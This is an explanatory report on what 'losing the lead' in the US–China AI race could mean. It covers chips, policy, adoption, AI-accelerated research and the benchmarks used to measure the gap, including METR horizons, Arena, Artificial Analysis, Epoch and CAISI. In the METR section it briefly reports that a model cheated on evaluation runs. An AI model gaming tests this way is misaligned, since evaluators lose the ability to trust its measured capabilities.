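# Losing the lead in AI: what it means, how it is measured, and how the United States would respond to a stronger foreign model

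## What is the AI race between the United States and China?

The AI race is the usual name for the competition between the United States and China, and between companies in the two countries, to build the most capable artificial intelligence and put it to use. The US government officially adopted the phrase in 2025. American officials say their country is ahead, but nobody in Washington has settled what the lead consists of or how to tell if it were lost. Much of US policy on chips, energy and the regulation of AI companies still rests on the belief that the United States is ahead and has to stay there.

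### Models, weights and chips

The competitors are mostly companies, and their main product is the large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text and code and can then write, program, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. Models drop out of that group quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days that month. Developers also hold some models back, so it helps to distinguish the public frontier (the best models anyone can use) from the internal frontier (the best models that exist, released or not).

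Training an AI model produces a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access through its own service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so others can download, run and alter the model. In the Brookings podcast discussion *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a technology official in the Obama White House, compared using a closed model to eating at a restaurant and having an open-weight model to getting the recipe. Developers of open-weight models usually don't release everything that went into making them, however. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models whose developers also release the training data and code, and classifies the best-known Chinese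 models as open-weight only.

Almost any cloud company can sell access to an open-weight model, which pushes the price down. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported that in July 2026 DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens (fragments of words) for one of its models, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18 for the same model. Edelman described European worries that Washington might one day cut off a closed American model on which European companies had come to depend, and that Chinese models might carry unknown security risks.

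Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic has accused several Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models on a large scale, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar campaigns. Chan argued in testimony to a House of Representatives committee (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026) that distillation explains only part of Chinese progress, because Chinese labs also publish original research that American researchers respect.

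Training an AI model and running it for millions of users both require huge numbers of computing chips. The supply chain for the leading chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs them, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines it needs from ASML in the Netherlands. Jared Cohen of Goldman Sachs described this chain in TIME's *The Complicated Stakes of the AI Race Between the U.S. and China* and cited estimates that put China's output of leading-edge AI chips at 3% of the American total. The reliance on so few companies gives the United States leverage, which it uses through export controls. These are rules that require a licence to sell or supply certain goods to certain countries or firms, and since October 2022 they have restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China.

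Higher American spending widens the gap. Alibaba, one of the richest Chinese competitors, plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Chan thinks the export controls have slowed Chinese labs in the near term but have also driven Beijing to build its own chip industry. Chinese-designed chips took nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90% or more of that market before 2023.

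### The companies and the government bodies

Three American developers lead the field: Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google, whose Google DeepMind division builds Gemini. Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models. The Chinese developers mentioned most often are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai (GLM) and MiniMax. Chinese developers have mostly published their models' weights, while the leading American ones mostly have not. But Alibaba sells its newest model, Qwen4-Max, as a closed service, and Google, OpenAI and Nvidia all publish some open-weight models.

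In the US government, AI strategy comes largely from David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Michael Kratsios directed as of July 2025, according to ExecutiveGov. In the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls. It also keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations that US firms may not supply without a licence. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models, including Chinese ones.

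Congress can write controls into law, decides how much money the agencies get, and holds hearings. Chan spoke in April 2026 at a hearing of the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge".

### How "race" became official language

The clearest official statement of the race is The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), whose cover reads "Winning the Race". It was published on 23 July 2025, six months after the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 startled American investors and officials. The same day, at an event called "Winning the AI Race", President Trump declared that America had started the race and was going to win it, as Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* reported. The plan's introduction, signed by Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance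 in artificial intelligence". A few lines later, it compares this race with the space race.

Under the plan, winning includes having the world's most powerful AI systems and leading in their application. The White House identifies slow adoption in large organisations, rather than a shortage of good models, as the present bottleneck. Another aim is for allies to build on American technology. The reasoning is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits, so the United States should export its whole "stack" of hardware, models, software, applications and standards before its rivals export theirs.

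The White House concluded that America needs leading open-weight models because they could become the standard in parts of business and research worldwide. It also called for closer tracking of advanced chips, to keep them from adversaries, and for new controls on components of chipmaking machines.

The plan contains no date, score or event that would mark the end of the race. It also assumes that the United States is ahead. The White House reasoned that, because of this lead, dangers found in American frontier models are a preview of what foreign adversaries will have in the near future. This reasoning holds only while the lead lasts, because if a Chinese model were ahead, CAISI could test every American model and still miss the most important capability. The plan does, however, also assign CAISI to assess US and adversary systems and the state of the competition, so CAISI comes closest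 to being the official judge of who is ahead.

Beijing published its own "Global AI Governance Action Plan" around the same time. DW called its tone less adversarial, but that is weak evidence of how China acts. China has had a national AI development plan since 2017, and its chip programme is intensive.

### Is it a race?

Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, put the question to Kyle Chan and Edelman in June 2026, and both said no. Chan's reason was that the two countries want different things. American labs are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any mental task a person can. Chinese policymakers take AI just as seriously, in Chan's account, but want it in factories, hospitals, drug discovery and government offices, and care much less about who reaches AGI first. If the two countries have different goals,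 it makes little sense to ask who is ahead.

Edelman agreed, and said that in the United States the race looks like a rationalisation that came after the policy. Hass had just observed that the Trump administration uses the race to explain why it wants to produce more energy and limit regulation of AI companies. Edelman argued that American politics responds well to a competitor, as it did to the Soviet Union, so people who want something for other reasons have an incentive to point to a competitor. Axios had gone further a year earlier, calling the race "more a convenient fiction" than a real conflict and tracing much of the talk of beating China to the AI industry.

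But U.S. officials speak of a race, and both governments act as if they are in one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in a clip that Brookings played, said that China was trailing substantially and that the United States wanted to keep its lead. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". The United States restricts China's supply of chips, and China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through those restrictions. Chan, who dislikes the race metaphor, compares the Chinese chip effort to the Manhattan Project. Edelman conceded that some people on both sides sincerely see a race, and thought the idea was more deeply rooted in China than in America, which is somewhat at odds with Chan's view that China is focused on manufacturing.

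Cohen took a position in between, writing in TIME that there are several races, including one for the best closed model and another for the dominant open one. Cohen wrote that leadership in any of them will often be partial and temporary.

Much of the disagreement is about whether it matters who gets a capability first. For most economic uses, it may not matter much. A manufacturer that gets a better model three months after its foreign competitor loses three months, but how quickly it reorganises its work around the model probably matters more. The sceptics concede that being first can matter for cyberattacks. Chan told Hass that it would be bad for the United States if China were first to a model at the level of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is especially good at finding software flaws, and could test it on American defences.

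The sceptics seem right that "race" is a poor description, since the two countries share no finish line, but Washington could still believe it was losing one. If Edelman is right about motive, news of a Chinese lead would mostly strengthen the case for policies officials already wanted, such as faster permits for data centres or lighter regulation, but if the fear is sincere, the news might lead to measures nobody had planned. Earlier scares are the best evidence of which explanation is right.

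### Which models count as foreign

In this debate, a foreign lead means a Chinese one. The introduction to the Action Plan refers only to "global competitors", but readers took this to mean China. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, described the plan on the day of its release as a policy for the race with China. This is partly because the developers near the top of the public rankings are American or Chinese, although companies elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, also build capable models. The other reason is political. The White House treats allies as customers for American AI and as partners in export controls, so if a French or Japanese model took first place, Washington would probably see it as a commercial setback and be much less alarmed about security.

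A model's nationality can be hard to determine. Google DeepMind began as a London start-up and still has its headquarters there, but Google bought it in 2014. Chan counts it as American, as most people do, on the rule that a lab takes the nationality of its parent company.

Open weights further complicate the rule that a model belongs to its developer's home country. Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Once an American company has downloaded such a model, adapted it and put it on American servers, the Chinese developer no longer controls how it runs, although what the developer trained into the weights remains. Chan attributes Chinese labs' closeness to the frontier partly to smuggled chips, computing power outside China and distillation, so a Chinese model may also depend on American hardware and American models. The rule is still the most workable one, if only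 because export controls apply to countries and companies.

### Early December 2026

The best American models were clearly ahead at the start of December 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with 65 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines several tests into one score, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The order of the American models depends on the test, and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first. The strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had scored 46 in late October. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro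 Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the leaders at that time, but the release of Fable 5.2 widened the gap to about 19. The gap looks smaller when measured in time, since Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier. That comparison leaves out closed Chinese models such as Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba launched on 16 November. China already led among open-weight models, as the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's count.

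## What could "losing the lead" mean?

Around the time of President Trump's May 2026 summit in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington could have useful talks with China about AI "because we are in the lead". The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reported the remark and called it an open question whether the lead would last. Bessent didn't explain what the lead consisted of. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser under President Biden, has argued in Foreign Affairs that Washington needs a clear definition of success to prevail over China in technology, but Washington still doesn't have one for AI.

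People use "the lead" to mean at least six different things: having the best publicly available model, being some number of months ahead, having the best model whether released or not, getting AI adopted and sold most widely, making the best use of AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and holding an advantage so large that no rival could recover. A country could lose one of these and keep the rest. Some losses might last only a few weeks, but a loss of the sixth kind would be permanent.

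The best-known breakdown of the AI race comes from Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, and Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, whose article *The Real AI Race* appeared in Foreign Affairs in 2025. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, their own summary of the article, lists five races with China. The countries compete to innovate (the sprint for AGI), to use AI in national security organisations, to integrate it into the economy, and to build the technology that the rest of the world runs on. The fifth is a "race to the bottom", in which both sides cut corners on safety. Kahl and Mitre think the United States might have a narrow lead in the sprint for AGI but is in a far more precarious position in the other four races. Even that lead seemed fragile to them, because the best Chinese models were only months behind.

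The race to the bottom fits awkwardly in that list, since nobody would want to win it. The other four races overlap with most of the six meanings. But Kahl and Mitre don't separate released models from unreleased ones. They also doubt that being first will prove decisive, so their list doesn't include an advantage that no rival could overcome.

### The best public model

When journalists, investors and AI companies talk about the lead, they mostly mean the public frontier. In this sense, the United States would lose the lead when a Chinese developer released a model that beat every American one. The loss could easily be partial. The ranking of American models depends on the test, and a Chinese model could likewise be the best at programming but mediocre at something else.

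Losing the top spot to a Chinese model would be the easiest loss to reverse, because American developers release flagship models so often that the Chinese one might lead only until the next release. The loss might also make little practical difference. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Kahl judged that the best Chinese models were already almost as good as the best American ones for drafting, translation, routine code and customer service.

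### The number of months

Officials and researchers often express the lead as time. The Cipher Brief cites estimates that Chinese open models are three to seven months behind the best American ones. The lead would be gone when the lag reached zero. There are two ways to measure the lag. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, and the forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal if both sides improve at the same steady pace.

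A lead of the same number of months can represent very different gaps in ability. This is easiest to see with the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives a model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long human experts need for each, usually by timing them. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, although the model usually works several times faster.

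If the horizon doubles every four months, a developer that is m months ahead has a model whose horizon is 2^(m/4) times as long. An eight-month lead makes it 4 times as long. Anthropic has proposed that the United States aim for a lead of 12 to 24 months, and a 24-month lead would make the horizon 64 times as long.

The gap in capability can therefore grow even when the lag is constant. Say the leader's model can do 16-hour tasks and the follower, eight months behind, has a model that can do 4-hour tasks, a difference of 12 hours. A year later both figures have doubled three times, to 128 hours and 32 hours, and the difference is 96 hours. The lag is still eight months, but the leader's model can now do tasks that would take an expert more than three working weeks, while the follower's can do tasks that would take less than one.

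Whether this matters depends on what the AI is for. The lag is the right measure for reaching a threshold, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network, because the follower always crosses it eight months after the leader. But in a war, for example, the important thing would be how much more one side can do at a given moment, and the lag leaves out most of that information.

Four months is close to METR's recent figures. METR's original estimate, from March 2025, was a doubling about every seven months since 2019. (A news report by Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), gives four months as the original figure, but that is closer to the later trend.) With more tasks, METR (2026) found 131 days for models since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, and 89 days for models since 2024. Metavert's *METR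 Benchmarking*, a company blog page that drew on METR's data file in October 2026, gives the later fit since 2023 as about 129 days. The choice of trend has little effect on short leads and an enormous effect on long ones:

| Trend | Doubling time | Factor for an 8-month lead | Factor for a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 2.4 | 13 |
| Models since 2023 (later fit) | 129 days | 3.7 | 51 |
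| Worked example | 4 months | 4 | 64 |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 6.7 | about 300 |

The horizons have become hard to measure. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the task set behind these figures. According to Metavert, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated, and METR endorsed none of the three. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially, while models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement.

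Success on long test tasks also doesn't carry over neatly to ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside two AI companies to estimate that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from the benchmarks had implied tasks more than 30 times longer. If tests overstate the task lengths of American and Chinese models by the same factor, the ratio between them doesn't change. But Naam also finds that real task lengths are growing much more slowly than the extrapolations predict, so a lead of a given number of months amounts to a smaller difference in the length of tasks models can do.

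To reverse a loss in this sense, the United States would have to improve faster than China, because matching its pace would leave the lag unchanged. In the worked example, an American lab eight months behind would need another eight months to catch up, even if its models' horizon doubled every two months while the Chinese leader's doubled every four.

### Unreleased models

AI companies have working models long before they sell them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* described three unreleased Anthropic models that METR learned about during an 11-week assessment. Anthropic had finished training them between July and October 2026. Rodriguez pointed out in early November, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, that all three were better than anything the public had seen.

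The gap between companies' internal models and the best public models can be as large as the supposed US lead over China. Metavert cites METR estimates that in early 2026 the best public models had an 80% time horizon of about 1.5 hours, while internal models probably had one of 3 to 4 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the internal models were roughly four to six months ahead.

Safety researchers care most about this frontier, and so do officials who fear a surprise. The United States would lose it when a Chinese lab finished training a model stronger than any in an American lab, even if the model wasn't released. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that Chinese companies also run models that outsiders can't examine, so the real gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. The United States could also seem to have lost the lead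 when it hadn't, if a Chinese model topped every public ranking while Anthropic or OpenAI was still testing a better one.

An American lab could retake the lead in unreleased models the same way it could retake the lead in public ones, by training a better model. But the US government might not know that the country had lost the lead, and a response that began six months late would start from further behind.

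### Adoption and market share

David Sacks has offered one of the few numerical tests of victory. Kahl and Mitre quote him as saying that America is winning if 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack and losing if 80 percent uses the Chinese one. The test does not cover the wide range of outcomes in between, including the likely one in which both countries have large shares.

Chan described a difference in goals, which JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) interprets as two bets on how the competition will be won. The United States expects the best models to bring a lasting strategic advantage, while China expects more from cheap, good-enough models that it can use widely at home and sell abroad. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, McDonald and Burrows side with China's bet because they think the ability to use AI on a large scale matters far more than having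 the most powerful model.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the historical case for this view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). The book studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which nearly every part of an economy can use. Ding argues that inventing such a technology first brings a country little lasting power, and that the large gains come later, when firms in ordinary industries adopt it. Those gains depend on a broad supply of engineers who know how to apply the technology. China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* says that technologies "only make their mark" once they reach a population of potential users.

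Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. In explaining Britain's rise, Ding stresses the spread of iron machinery through many trades and the mechanics who could build and repair it, while the usual explanation gives most of the credit to cotton and the steam engine. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy, largely by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. A century later Japan took large parts of the world market in memory chips and consumer electronics. Many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, but it never did, because computing spread more widely through the American economy. According to The New Yorker's summary of Ding, American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars.

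If Ding is right, China could have the best model for years without becoming the stronger power. The United States would lose the lead if AI raised productivity across the Chinese economy while American firms were slow to change. The loss would take decades to become obvious. It would also take a long time to undo, because replacing data centres and retraining engineers takes a company much longer than switching models, which it can do in an afternoon.

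Analysts disagree about which country is ahead in adopting technology. Ding argued in an interview with The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. Kahl and Mitre point out that China is installing far more industrial robots in its factories than any other country. The Cipher Brief cites a Stanford ranking that puts the United States 24th for AI adoption, at 28 percent, but the leaders it names are Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, so this is little evidence about China.

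The strongest reason to doubt that Ding's history applies to AI is that a good AI model can help design a better one, whereas earlier technologies, such as power stations, didn't improve themselves. The firm that builds a model is the first to use it this way, so it can benefit before thousands of other firms adopt the technology. But this would overturn Ding's conclusion only if the firm's gains grew large enough, and stayed private long enough, to outweigh everything that happens in the rest of the economy.

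### Armed forces and intelligence agencies

The US intelligence agencies' threat assessment of March 2026 called China the most capable competitor in AI and said it aims to displace the United States as the leader by 2030. For armed forces and intelligence agencies, leading means being able to use the technology, and a slightly better model does not guarantee that. The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb AI.

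The United States could have the world's best models and still be behind in using them for national security. Anthropic was the first company to put a frontier model on classified government networks, and it had a $200 million Pentagon contract. After it refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI's models were available to the Pentagon only through the cloud, which rules out building them into weapons that have to work when an enemy cuts the connection. Kahl and Mitre add that national security agencies lack early access to new models and buy slowly, whereas the Chinese state can direct its technology companies to work with the military.

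This loss might show up in a war, in a large exercise, or in a Chinese intelligence success that American agencies couldn't explain, but it wouldn't show up on a leaderboard. Repairing it would take years of purchasing, training and testing, and a country that discovered the problem during a war might not have that long. Cyberattacks are the main exception to this slow timetable, since an agency can use a new model against a foreign network without first building ships or retraining an army. JPMorganChase thinks a model such as Mythos could widen the differences between countries overnight.

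### A decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin writes that Washington's strategy assumes a version of this idea, that whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent advantage. Graylin thinks that assumption deserves much closer scrutiny. The United States would lose the lead in this sense if China gained the power to stop it from ever catching up.

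The argument that a small lead could grow into such an advantage goes roughly as follows:

1. A developer with a slightly better model uses it to do AI research.
2. The research goes faster, so the next model arrives sooner and is better at research than the last one.
3. This keeps happening, because shortages of chips, data or good ideas don't slow it down.
4. Rivals can't copy the results fast enough to get the same benefit.
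5. The developer, or its government, turns the gap into power over its rivals before they can respond.

There is now good evidence that AI speeds up AI research. METR's assessment found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR thought AI might account for 80 per cent of the acceleration and ruled out more training compute as the cause. Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the speed-up to higher spending and other inputs.

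Even if the leader only doubles its pace, the two ways of counting a lag give different results. Suppose the leader starts eight months ahead, with a horizon four times as long as the rival's, and now doubles it every two months while the rival still takes four. After a year the leader's horizon is 32 times as long. The leader passed the rival's present level only ten months ago, but the rival would need 20 months at its current pace to reach the leader's present level. The backward-looking count therefore makes the rival look much closer than it is.

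A runaway requires the pace of progress to keep rising, so a pace that doubles once and then stays there is still far from one. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it also admits, in extracts reproduced in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the models were improving only about twice as fast. Either the staff overestimated their gains, or something other than their own labour was holding the work back. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also warns that an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

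People still do the parts of research that are hardest to check. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimated that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, but said that humans remained central. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported.

The most common objection to the idea of a decisive advantage is that rivals can copy the leader quickly. They can distil its model, steal its weights, or work out how it was built. A lab can prevent distillation by keeping its best model to itself, but then it can't sell the model, and thieves could still take it or staff could leak how it works. Anthropic appears to take the danger of copying seriously. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, defended the blacked-out passages partly because publishing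 them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported.

But a given delay in copying leaves a rival further behind when progress is faster. Suppose the rival always gets the leader's methods six months late. If the horizon doubles every four months, the leader's horizon is less than three times as long as the rival's. If research sped up until the horizon doubled every month, the leader's would be 64 times as long. Steady imitation is therefore enough to prevent a runaway lead only if progress doesn't accelerate much, or if the delay shrinks along with the doubling time.

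Then the leader would have to turn better models into power. Outside cyberattacks, armed forces have been slow to adopt AI, which is a strong reason to doubt this step. Another is that China and America have nuclear weapons, which an AI advantage would somehow have to neutralise. The argument rests mainly on three premises: that research keeps accelerating, that rivals stay too far behind to copy it, and that the winner can quickly turn the result into dominance. The evidence from Anthropic is almost entirely about the first premise.

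The argument is weaker for China than for the United States because China has fewer chips. Research agents need a great deal of computing power. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of it a day in October 2026, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Kahl estimated that the United States had about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and China about 10 percent. Chan told Congress that if only computing power and the race to AGI mattered, the United States would have the decisive advantage. A Chinese lab that took first place with a new method would have far fewer chips for the research that might extend its lead, and American labs could use the same method on a much larger scale once they had worked it out.

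## How is the distance between US and Chinese models measured?

Testers estimate the distance in months between American and Chinese models indirectly. They give the models questions or tasks, combine the results into a score, and convert the difference between scores into time. Every step involves choices that change the answer a lot. When DeepSeek released its open-weight model V4 Pro in April 2026, estimates of how far it trailed the American frontier ranged from about two months to about eight.

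Most figures for the gap between US and Chinese models come from four measures. Arena ranks models by public votes, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the evaluations by CAISI, the US government's testing body, both use a statistical technique from educational testing.

### Votes on Arena

Arena is a website that shows a user two answers to the same prompt without saying which models wrote them. The user votes for the better one. From the votes Arena calculates a rating for every model, much as chess federations rate players. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other:

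P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B. If they are equal, each model should win half the votes. If A is 400 points ahead, its odds of winning are 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

The best-known figure for the gap between the two countries comes from these ratings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reported 1,503 points for the top American model and 1,464 for the top Chinese model in March 2026. Stanford HAI described the 39-point difference as a lead of 2.7% and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". In press coverage of the figure, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) stayed close to Stanford's wording. Wilkins (2026) made a stronger claim in the headline, *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race*, but acknowledged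 in the article that American models still had the edge on Arena.

The formula converts a 39-point lead into odds of 10^(39/400), or about 1.25 to 1, so the American model should win about 56% of the votes, excluding ties.

The 2.7% doesn't mean anything, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. For the same reason, 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any predictions. The ratings would then be 2,503 and 2,464, and the lead would be 1.6%. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points instead, the lead would be 8.4%. The American model would win 56% of the votes in all three cases.

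Stanford HAI's other percentages also need to be converted into expected shares of votes. In February 2025, DeepSeek R1 was 5 points, or "0.4%", behind the best American model, so it should have won slightly more than 49% of the votes between them. In May 2023, the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 174 points, which Stanford HAI gave as 15.2%. With that lead, the closed model should have won about 73% of the votes.

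A 56% share of the votes is a small lead, but the difference in ability could still be large. Most people don't ask Arena's models to do a week of programming, and voters often can't check the answer to a very hard question. If two models were equally good on nine prompts out of ten, and the better model won every vote on the tenth, it would get only 55% of the votes overall.

Arena can also favour companies that know the site well. A 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, cited by Stanford HAI, found that developers could privately test several variants of a model, and that extra data from Arena-style contests improved a model's results on tests derived from Arena. The ratings Stanford HAI used do include "style control", which adjusts for voters' preference for long or neatly formatted answers.

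### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis runs its own set of tests and reports the weighted average of the results as an index out of 100. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on this index in November 2026. The index is easy to understand and covers new models within days of release, so journalists and bloggers often use it.

However, somebody has to choose the weights, and the ranking can depend on them. Say model A scores 90 on programming and 50 on factual knowledge, while model B scores 80 and 70. If programming counts for 70% of the index, A wins 78 to 77. With equal weights, B wins 75 to 70. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of the index in July 2026. Chinese developers have done especially well at programming, so these weights probably made the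 gap look smaller than a broader set of tests would have.

Artificial Analysis has since changed the method and added tests, including one for how often a model makes up facts. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in late November that Chinese models had fallen slightly further behind on the added tests. Some of the apparent widening of the gap that autumn therefore came from the change in method, although American companies had also released much better models.

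The newsletter Interconnects argued that the index was probably a little unrepresentative of the true frontier, because a model can do dramatically worse on one test and still have a good average. Scores also can't go above 100, so the same improvement in ability adds fewer points as a model's score approaches 100. scaling01 still thinks the index ranks models well for everyday usefulness, which may be what most customers want to know.

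### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, uses item response theory to build its index instead of choosing weights by hand. Examiners developed the method to compare students who had sat different exams. If one student gets 70% on an easy paper and another gets 60% on a hard one, the examiner needs to know roughly how hard each paper was to decide who did better. Item response theory uses all the results to estimate the students' abilities and the difficulty of the papers at the same time.

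*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, applies this to AI models and benchmarks, as researchers call standard tests. In the current version, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope shows how sharply the benchmark separates models near that level. In Epoch's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. When a model improves from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

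Epoch's scale, like Arena's, has no natural zero, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get a rating, because its level is hard to judge from scores near 0% or 100%. Each rating comes with a 90% interval, which is often wide enough to include the ratings of several rival models.

The main advantage of this method is that models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 through a chain of overlapping benchmarks, even if no single benchmark was useful for both. Epoch can therefore build a long history of model capabilities, which it needs to measure a lag in months.

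AI capability may consist of several distinct skills. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* splits it into four, partly because some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI models, which no single order of difficulty can represent. If American and Chinese models have different strengths, their positions on a single scale depend on which tests happen to be in the data. The statistical method may also suit AI models poorly. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that examiners designed item response theory for large numbers of students and fairly few questions, whereas AI researchers have few models and very many questions. AI models also tend to fall into clusters of similar ability, which human exam-takers generally don't.

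### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI uses a simpler version of the same theory and applies it to single tasks. The probability that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The formula has no separate slope for each task, so it assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. CAISI then rescales θ so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by 10, as on Arena. The two kinds of rating are closely related, but CAISI's in effect compares a model with a task instead of with another model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement, covers both.

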